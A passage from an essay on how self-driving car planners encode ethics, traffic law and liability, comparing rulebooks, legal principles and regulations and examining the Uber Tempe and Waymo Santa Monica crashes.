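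This is a strong objection to inferring a rule from clicks, but it doesn't rule out letting the public choose a rule directly. Bigman and Gray came closer to that when they asked people to choose between a car that took personal traits into account and one that used only circumstances such as the number of people at risk. About 90 percent chose the second. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly favors norms that people could agree on for each kind of system over adding up everyone's preferences.

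A majority could agree on an unfair rule, and Awad and colleagues themselves say that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Preference data are better suited to questions that a rule protecting everyone leaves open, such as how much delay people accept to give a cyclist more room. Geisslinger's survey on dividing risk between two strangers was closer to this use.

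## Traffic law and ethics codes as the source of the rules

Legislatures have been writing traffic rules for more than a century. These rules cover ordinary trips as well as emergencies, they bind everyone on the road, and the public can change them through elections. A designer could therefore take a planner's limits from the law instead of from a moral theory or a survey. But human drivers often bend traffic rules, sometimes for good reasons, and a programmer has to decide in advance when a car may do the same.

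### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle blocking its lane. The car can stop, cross the center line into the oncoming lane or use the shoulder on the right. Their planner chooses the steering that minimizes a cost:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ(i) is the steering angle. A large C₁ keeps the car close to the path, and a large C₂ keeps the steering gentle. The designer can add more costs, or constraints that the car must meet regardless of the costs. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and constraints to the absolute rules of deontology.

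They make avoiding collisions a constraint. A designer could instead make hitting a pedestrian a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel, but such unequal numbers can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. They propose three rules in the style of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Don't collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Don't collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
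3. Don't collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or 2.

To apply these rules, the car only has to tell a cyclist from a van, whereas the Munich planner also has to estimate injuries. The drawback is that the car would accept any amount of property damage to avoid bruising a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept this in return for a clear priority on human life, since unavoidable collisions should be rare.

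Gerdes and Thornton prefer to treat traffic laws as costs, even though constraints might seem the natural choice here too. People roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that drivers weigh the law against safety and convenience, and that the public might reject a car that held up traffic by following the law rigidly.

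In their simulation, a car with hard constraints at the lane edges remained stopped behind the obstacle, creating an even larger obstacle for the traffic behind it. When costs replaced these constraints, the car's behavior depended on their weights. In a passing zone, where the center line had a low cost, the car passed on the left, but the constraint against collisions allowed this only when no traffic was coming. Where the oncoming lane was too dangerous, the car could use the shoulder. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

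A penalty lets the car distinguish between short and long delays. Suppose that each second of waiting adds 1 point and crossing the line adds 30. The car then waits for a delivery driver who will be back in 20 seconds, but it drives around a broken-down truck. It has to predict how long the obstacle will stay. If the planner counts only the next 10 seconds of delay, waiting never adds more than 10 points, and the car stays behind the truck indefinitely.

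### Rulebooks

When no path meets every constraint, Gerdes and Thornton's method replaces the constraints with large penalties, the largest being for the most important rules. This only approximates a ranking. If the penalty is 100 points for hitting an object and 1 point for each meter driven across the line, the car will hit the object to avoid driving 101 meters across the line.

A rulebook makes the ranking exact. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues used the method for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy and describe it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule r gives an outcome x a number r(x) that measures how badly x breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, r(x) could be the number of seconds spent above 45, or those seconds multiplied by the highest excess speed. For a rule against hitting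 people, r(x) could be the energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so braking would still lower r(x) when the car can't avoid the collision.

A rulebook ranks its rules by priority, although it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. Svegliato and colleagues' moral constraint can leave the car without a policy, but a rulebook can't, because it doesn't forbid any outcome.

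Censi and colleagues apply this to a blocked lane with four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive up to the obstacle | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | No | Yes | No |
| C: cross the line | No | No | Yes |
| D: cross the line on a longer path | No | No | Yes |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the rule for short paths ranks lowest. The car takes path C if leaving enough room ranks above staying in the lane, and path B if the order is reversed. A designer who ranks neither above the other still rules out A and D, but leaves the choice between B and C to whoever builds the planner. If staying in the lane ranked above everything else, the car would never cross the line, however long it had to wait.

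In a second experiment, the ranking of collisions changed which vehicle the car hit. The car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second (21 mph) when it suddenly detected a vehicle in each lane, 12 meters ahead and moving slowly toward it. It needed about 13 meters to stop, so it couldn't avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

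The second ranking places avoiding blame above reducing the severity of a crash. If it were applied strictly, the car would choose a fatal collision that was someone else's fault over a scrape that was its own fault. A designer could prevent this by ranking harm to people above both collision rules, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their sample hierarchy.

Strict rankings also give tiny differences too much influence. Suppose the rule about leaving room requires 1.5 meters and the lane allows 1.49. If that rule ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line to gain one centimeter. Designers can soften this by giving two rules the same rank and adding up their violations with weights. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes two special cases of a rulebook: a weighted sum, where all the rules share one rank, and a strict ranking, where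 each rule has its own.

In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They wanted a shared base rulebook to which each country could add its own rules. However, a new rule is certain to preserve earlier rankings of outcomes only if it has the lowest priority, and a local safety rule should rank higher than that.

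They also argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. *ScenicRules* (2026) takes a partly different approach, using an algorithm that swaps the priorities of rule groups until they best match people's judgments of example drives. It also allows different rankings in different situations. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above road rules, so that it can drive against the flow of traffic.

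### When the law itself makes an exception

In a rulebook, crossing a solid line to get around a stalled vehicle is a violation outweighed by a more important rule, but it may not be a violation under the law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that stores each traffic rule with its exceptions, such as the one that lets a car cross a solid line with caution in this situation. The system can therefore tell a justified crossing from an offense, which matters to anyone who later reviews the car's records.

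Gerdes moved toward this view himself. According to Stanford HAI, he worked with the carmaker Ford, which has a policy of always following the law, to find out whether that policy could apply to automated driving. Their answer appeared in D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2016, Gerdes had suggested treating traffic laws as costs. In 2022, he and his co-authors treated explicit traffic laws as binding, with one exception:

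- The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful action would work, following the rule would do more harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise, it obeys every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, it may choose the maneuver that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

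The exception comes from the necessity defense, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's standard jury instructions, for example, require that the danger was real and imminent, that the defendant had no other reasonable way to avoid it, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

When a lane is blocked, the car's behavior depends on the wording of the local traffic code. If the code allows drivers to cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the car may pass a double-parked van when it is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, the car has to wait, because nobody is about to be hurt. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may slow traffic. They want developers to ask regulators to change bad rules, which would make the decision public instead of leaving it to each company's programmers.

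In a harder case, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car when it is too late to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian, because swerving would breach its duty to the other driver.

This principle avoids ranking people, but it can require a bad outcome. The duty of care includes a minimum distance between vehicles that is larger than needed to avoid contact. Read strictly, the principle requires the car to hit the pedestrian even if it could squeeze past the oncoming vehicle without a crash. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a minimum distance can rule out useful escape maneuvers, so the outcome depends heavily on the distance the developer chooses.

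Their exception is also narrower than the law it comes from, because it covers only imminent collisions. They cite a California case about reckless driving to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that no citizen need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A court might excuse a human driver for speeding to a hospital, but a car that follows these principles would keep to the limit.

### The Rules of the Road Advisor

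Rulebooks and D'Amato and colleagues' principles determine what the car does, while the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA) only gives it advice. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher built RoTRA from the UK Highway Code (*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, 2022). They worked through all 307 rules by hand, left out those that make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the one about tinted glasses, and split others into parts. They ended up with 313 rules in the programming language Prolog.

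The car sends RoTRA a context ("standard" or "emergency"), a list of its beliefs about its surroundings, and a list of its intentions. A rule applies if its context matches and the car's lists contain every belief and intention in the rule. RoTRA returns the actions from all the rules that apply. Following the Highway Code's wording, it labels each action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it.

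Rule 226, for example, became two Prolog rules. If the car believes that visibility is seriously reduced, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights. If it believes that visibility is clear, it must turn off its fog lights. A car that leaves a foggy area with its fog lights on receives four instructions: turn them off, drive with care and attention, show consideration for others and don't drive dangerously. Only the first is easy to program, and Collenette and colleagues leave the rest for others to define.

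RoTRA does not check whether its recommendations conflict. Collenette and colleagues suggest that a "must" should normally take priority over a "should" and that the car can choose between two "shoulds". They also noticed, but did not program, a hierarchy in the Highway Code in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the everyday rules. Without this hierarchy, a car at roadworks could receive two instructions marked "must" and have no basis for choosing between them.

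To test the system, Collenette and colleagues built a simulated world of square cells, where each car could observe only nearby cells. Every test car tried to finish as quickly as possible. The "reactive" agent obeyed all the advice, while the "morally bankrupt" agent obeyed only advice marked "must". Traffic drove on the left, so a right turn crossed the oncoming lane.

| Test | Reactive agent | Morally bankrupt agent |
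|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeyed the light | Obeyed the light |
| Overtaking | Overtook safely and moved back to the left lane | Overtook safely but stayed in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn | Waited for traffic to pass, then turned | Turned in front of oncoming traffic |

A third agent also asked for advice about its expected next state, but it behaved exactly like the reactive one. Collenette and colleagues explain that many Highway Code rules refer to what a driver intends to do, so the reactive agent was already looking ahead.

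Like Svegliato and colleagues' constrained car, the morally bankrupt agent pursues its task as fast as a set of rules allows, but its rules come from the legal minimum. Collenette and colleagues would fail it in a driving test, although they describe it as "strictly speaking, driving legally". That description is doubtful, because driving with consideration for others was one of the agent's "musts", and they write later in the same paper that cutting in front of traffic violated this duty. The agent obeyed only the legal duties that it could interpret. The more specific "shoulds" make up for this by specifying what considerate driving involves at a right turn, so a designer who drops them also loses much of the content of the law. In Britain, a court may also take a breach of a "should" into account when it decides who is liable for a crash.

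The experiment is a demonstration, with three small scenarios and no figures for safety or delay. It shows more about auditing than safety. Because RoTRA is separate from the planner, an inspector can compare RoTRA's advice with the car's behavior without access to the manufacturer's code. The inspector can also tell whether the car ignored a rule or had a false belief about the road. This depends on the car reporting its actual beliefs, and Collenette and colleagues point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests.

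### What the official texts require

Official texts on self-driving cars add requirements that no human driver's code contains. Germany published the first major one in June 2017, a set of 20 rules written by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Traffic Technology Today reported that the cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement them. York University's *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) lists the main points: automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human driving, protecting human life comes first in any dangerous situation, and the system may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable.

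The full text also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It bars people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing anyone who had no part in creating it. It also states that nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another so that it is beyond ethical question.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, made parts of the ethics code legally binding. The Act covers cars that drive themselves within approved areas. Their accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering somebody, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. If a car could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example to get around a blocked lane, it must put itself into a safe state, usually a stop, and suggest a maneuver to a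 human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it.

An expert group chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, who had studied the social dilemma of self-driving cars, wrote a report for the European Commission in 2020 with 20 recommendations (Reed, 2021). The report is not binding, although the Munich team drew on it for their planner. It gives three options for traffic rules that a car might have good reason to break: change the rule, let the car break it, or hand the decision to a human. Germany chose the third, D'Amato and colleagues would usually choose the first, and Gerdes and Thornton's costs amount to the second. The report also recommends that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, who face more danger, rather than the reverse.

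Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Under the Act, a car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic offense is acceptably low. In June 2025, the government said that small pilot services could begin in spring 2026 and that the whole Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. Until then, the standard is mainly a guide to what manufacturers will have to prove.

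Only some of these clauses give a planner usable instructions.

| Requirement | Text | Use in a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Damage property before injuring people | German code and Act | Direct, as a ranking of rules |
| Ignore age, gender and constitution | German code and Act | Direct, by leaving these out of the planner's inputs |
| Stop and ask a human before breaking traffic law | German Act | Direct, where the traffic rule is explicit |
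| Don't sacrifice uninvolved people | German code | Only after somebody defines "uninvolved" |
| Don't offset victims, though reducing injuries may be justifiable | German code | Unclear |
| Give vulnerable road users more protection | EU report | Only after somebody says how much |
| Match a careful and competent driver | British Act | None for a single maneuver |

Even the direct clauses need interpretation. A car that ignores physical constitution presumably can't use a harm formula that predicts worse injuries for frail people, even to protect them. The Munich formula avoids this problem because it ignores personal characteristics.

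The clause on offsetting victims is the hardest to apply. A planner that minimizes total expected harm reduces injuries in general, but in a particular emergency it may do so by endangering one person to protect two. The code provides no test for distinguishing permitted programming from prohibited programming. D'Amato and colleagues' principles satisfy the prohibition more clearly because a car following them never draws a new person into a crash, though this sometimes means more harm overall.

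The British standard applies to a car's record rather than to individual decisions. An inspector could compare a fleet's crashes with those of careful drivers, but the standard doesn't specify how much room a planner should leave a cyclist. The idea of an "acceptably low" risk of an offense is more useful because it resembles a tolerance and doesn't require a probability of exactly zero, though somebody still has to decide what level is acceptable.

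### Casey's argument from liability

*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) argues that machine ethics addresses the wrong question. A profit-maximizing company will design its cars to minimize what it has to pay, so liability law, not moral theory, will shape how they behave. Casey borrows the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea of the "bad man", who cares nothing for ethics but obeys the law to avoid fines and jail.

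In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road. The car can hit them or swerve and overturn, which would injure its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its car causes. If each injury costs $1 million in compensation, hitting the teenagers costs $5 million and swerving costs $1 million, so the car swerves. Under contributory negligence, the company owes the teenagers nothing because their own carelessness contributed to the accident. The car therefore drives straight on, even though the moral situation is the same.

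Other liability rules create an even stranger incentive. California courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the blame. The company would then pay less by swerving if the teenagers were less than 80 percent at fault, but less by hitting them if their share were higher.

Casey also notes that when Tesla tied its driver-assistance system to the posted speed limit on some roads, hardly anyone asked whether that speed was the moral one. Casey concludes that "we, the people, will be the true engineers of machine morality," and that if people dislike how the cars behave, they should change the law until a selfish company has the same reasons to act well as a good one.

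This is plausible as a prediction about companies, but too simple. Casey recounts how a Mercedes-Benz executive implied in 2016 that the company's cars would save their passengers even at the expense of pedestrians. Mercedes-Benz soon insisted that he had been misquoted, but it was responding to criticism in the press, not to a change in liability. In a footnote, Casey accepts that bad publicity and uncertainty about how courts will rule complicate the calculation, but replies that a car designed to account for them would be more subtle and no more ethical.

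A more basic problem is that most of a car's choices are between lawful options. In the junction example, both routes to the office are legal, as is driving past a school at 15 mph or, on a quiet day, at 25. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes everyday conflicts between safety, legality and social norms that have no clearly best solution, such as whether to cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. The morally bankrupt agent is an example of a planner that makes choices the law leaves open by speed alone.

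Casey could answer that traffic law goes beyond explicit rules. The American model traffic code requires a speed that is "reasonable and prudent", and a company that ignored this would lose in court. But a developer has to turn "reasonable" into a number long before any judge rules on it. D'Amato and colleagues point out that few traffic cases reach the appeals courts and that one state's rulings do not bind another. Liability also covers only harms that somebody can sue over. A car that frightens children or makes cyclists stop using a road may never cost its manufacturer anything.

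Even in Casey's account, law can't replace moral argument, because voters need reasons to prefer one liability rule to another. Germany's commission of 14 experts included philosophers and theologians as well as lawyers and engineers. Casey also warns designers who rely on a company's goodwill that the company may drop a moral limit at the next product review if the limit costs money and has no legal backing.

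## Two collisions on public roads

Most of the planners described so far drove only in simulation. Federal investigators have documented two collisions in which cars on public roads faced similar choices. Neither car was exceeding the speed limit when it hit someone.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

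| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
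| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software did not identify her as crossing. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough to build a new history, the software still predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane.

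Uber's automated driving system never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for jaywalkers. Yet Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had foreseen the danger but relied on its operators to handle it, and it used motorized dummies to train them to watch for jaywalkers.

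### The one-second delay

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake for the next second, because Uber had designed it to pause whenever avoiding a crash would take very hard or sudden braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

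Uber added the delay because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently for nothing. This was a reasonable concern, because a car that stops without warning can be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many followed needless braking. The delay reduced the danger of rear-end crashes but increased the danger to others, mainly people in front of the car.

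After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car struck her at 39 mph. This rule treated all collisions as equally bad, so hard braking had no value once a collision was certain. nuTonomy's rulebooks could avoid this problem by scoring a collision according to the energy it transfers to a person.

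Removing the delay would not have been enough to save her, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 meters per second squared each second. Even if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Uber later raised that limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low 20s mph. It also removed the delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

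### The operator and the company

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the crash. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one in the fall of 2017, which let it run more cars. The company had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings.

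Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's system was designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about how fast the car was going. Still, the braking system Uber switched off might have saved her. After the crash, the two companies found a way to run both systems together.

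### Would a moral constraint have saved Herzberg?

A constraint on the planner alone would probably have made little difference. A ban on speeding would not have slowed the car, which was already within the limit. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk would not have helped much either, given the same predictions. Those predictions had Herzberg standing still or moving along the next lane, so her estimated risk would have stayed low until the last 1.5 seconds.

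The Munich team's method gives less weight to risks faced by people who break traffic rules. This could have counted against the pedestrian, because signs on the median prohibited crossing. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on the road.

A constraint on how to handle uncertainty would have been more useful, such as "slow down for anything on the road that the software can't classify consistently." The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Steady braking at 2.7 meters per second squared from there would have stopped it in time, and Uber's software could brake more than twice as hard. To follow this rule, the software only had to track what it had classified as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle as a single object getting closer to the car's lane, even if it never recognized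 a pedestrian.

Uber later made changes of this kind. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it treated jaywalking as something a pedestrian might do. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment, and avoided her. This is weak evidence about safety in general, because Uber was testing its software on a crash it already knew about. But it suggests that better tracking and prediction could have prevented this death without any new moral rule in the planner.

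A rule like this would also make the car slow down for many things that are not people, because a plastic bag or a patch of steam can confuse a classifier too. Someone would have to decide how many needless slowdowns are acceptable, as Uber had done with its one-second delay.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, then ran into the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it.

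The car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. She fell, then walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. An early police account in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* mentioned no injuries and gave the time as 7:40 a.m., but the NTSB puts the crash at about 8:30.

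### The modeled human driver

Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how the company uses it to test its software against other people's sudden moves. The comparison works roughly like this:

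1. The model estimates when an attentive driver would respond to the surprise, using data on human drivers.
2. It simulates three responses: braking, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. The braking force builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum.
3. It keeps the response with the best outcome.
4. Waymo compares that outcome with what its own software does.

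This is a demanding test of reactions because real drivers have to choose a direction without knowing the outcome, and all of them sometimes look away from the road. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who was responding to someone else's mistake with NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that the model relies on simplifying assumptions and that applying it sometimes takes expert judgment.

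In Santa Monica, a small difference in timing could account for the whole result. If the car and the modeled human both braked at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, a human who started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car would hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. Waymo's statement does not give the response time it assumed, so outsiders cannot check whether it was realistic. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, called on the company to share its video of the crash.

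### Reacting well and driving cautiously

Even if Waymo's figure is right, it measures only how well the car reacted. The reference driver is a model of how people respond to a surprise, so the comparison starts with a car already going 17 mph and does not test whether a careful person would have been driving that fast.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, thinks this is the more important question. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that calling such a crash unavoidable can "ring hollow" given how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the surroundings. He told Axios that such a driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken a different route. He also pointed out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

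Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car's braking reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the modeled human's would have reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93. The table applies these reductions to lower starting speeds to show how much the earlier choice of speed matters.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, car's reaction | Impact speed, modeled human's reaction |
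|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |

The slower human, at 10 mph, would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo car did at 17 mph. The real impact speeds would be even lower, because a slower vehicle also travels less distance before its brakes take effect. At 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped just short of her. Waymo can therefore be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, even though Koopman is right that it should have been going more slowly.

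The same distinction applies to Tempe, where the car reacted badly and was also going fast for experimental software. Uber later limited its tests to 25 mph. At that speed, even with its old braking limits, the car could have stopped in the distance that remained 1.2 seconds before the actual impact, if it had braked immediately.

### What the investigators asked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on January 28. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children nearby. It also planned to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether the software obeys posted speed limits, and what the car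 did after the collision.

In more specific follow-up questions, it asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how often its cars drive through them, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. It also asked for video of the incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for everyone nearby, which would help show whether the planner had allowed for a hidden child. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers.

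The NTSB released preliminary findings on March 3, 2026, without giving a probable cause. It found that the impact occurred about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. In November, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### A constraint for a child the car cannot see

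A moral constraint could have changed the outcome in Santa Monica more easily than in Tempe. Svegliato and colleagues' list of forbidden states, for example, limits the car to 10 mph below the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. On the Santa Monica street, that limit would have been 15 mph, slow enough for the car to stop in time by the calculation above.

The rule would have worked only if the car had classified the street as crowded before the girl appeared. Its sensors could not see her behind the SUV, but there were other clues. NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car's map could have included the school, and its clock showed that it was drop-off time.

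A planner that limits risk would not necessarily have used these clues. The Munich planner adds up the risk to the road users it has detected, so a child hidden behind an SUV adds nothing to the total. To account for her, a planner has to estimate how likely it is that someone is in the gap between two stopped vehicles, given the place and time. That probability is far higher outside a school at 8:30 a.m. than on the same street at midnight.

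Driving a hundred yards at 10 mph instead of 17 would add only about 8 seconds. Deciding where the rule should apply is harder. If it covered every row of parked cars, the car would have to drive slowly through much of the city all day. A rule limited to the signed 15 mph zone would have stopped applying 40 feet before the car reached the girl.

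## What a simulated comparison shows about safety

A lower speed would probably have spared the girl in Santa Monica, but one crash judged in hindsight can't show whether moral limits make self-driving cars safer in general. That depends on results over many trips, and most of the evidence so far comes from simulations that compare an amoral car with a moral one.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that automated cars will crash even if their sensors and software work perfectly. For example, a car waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on every side can't escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind it. He also argues that some decisions before a crash are moral. In his main example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit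 the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects course but will more likely cause a severe one.

A simple planner would choose the trajectory X with the lowest expected severity:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes trajectory X, and s(x) is how bad that outcome would be. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and s the hardest part morally. A programmer settles the car's decision months or years in advance, whereas a human driver decides in the moment. This is a good argument that a car's software contains moral choices, but it doesn't show that any particular way of making them reduces harm.

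### Five comparisons side by side

| Simulation | Compared with | Main measures | Other traffic | Perception | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City route planner | A car that minimizes travel time | Travel time, rule violations | Light or heavy pedestrian traffic, at random | Perfect | Three trips |
| Lane merge | A car that minimizes its own wait | Whether it lets others in, added waiting | Drivers who all follow the same model | Perfect | One merge with two places per lane |
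| Munich planner | A planner that ignores risk and one that minimizes its own | Estimated risk, harm in simulated crashes | Does not react | Positions supplied by the simulator | 2,000 scenarios |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner | A planner that minimizes its own risk | Estimated risk, distance, progress | Does not react | Positions supplied by the simulator | 683 scenarios |
| EthicAR | An agent with no risk limit and one that limits only its own risk | Estimated risk, time to collision | Taken from Waymo's recordings | Assumed accurate | 75 scenarios |

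These simulations show that the methods work as specified. The linear program finds the fastest route that obeys a rule, and the risk-sharing planners shift risk between people. The simulations also measure the drawbacks of obeying a rule, such as trips that take 15 to 20 percent longer under a ban on speeding. The results depend heavily on the settings. In one case, a change in tolerance turns a car that always lets others merge into one that never does.

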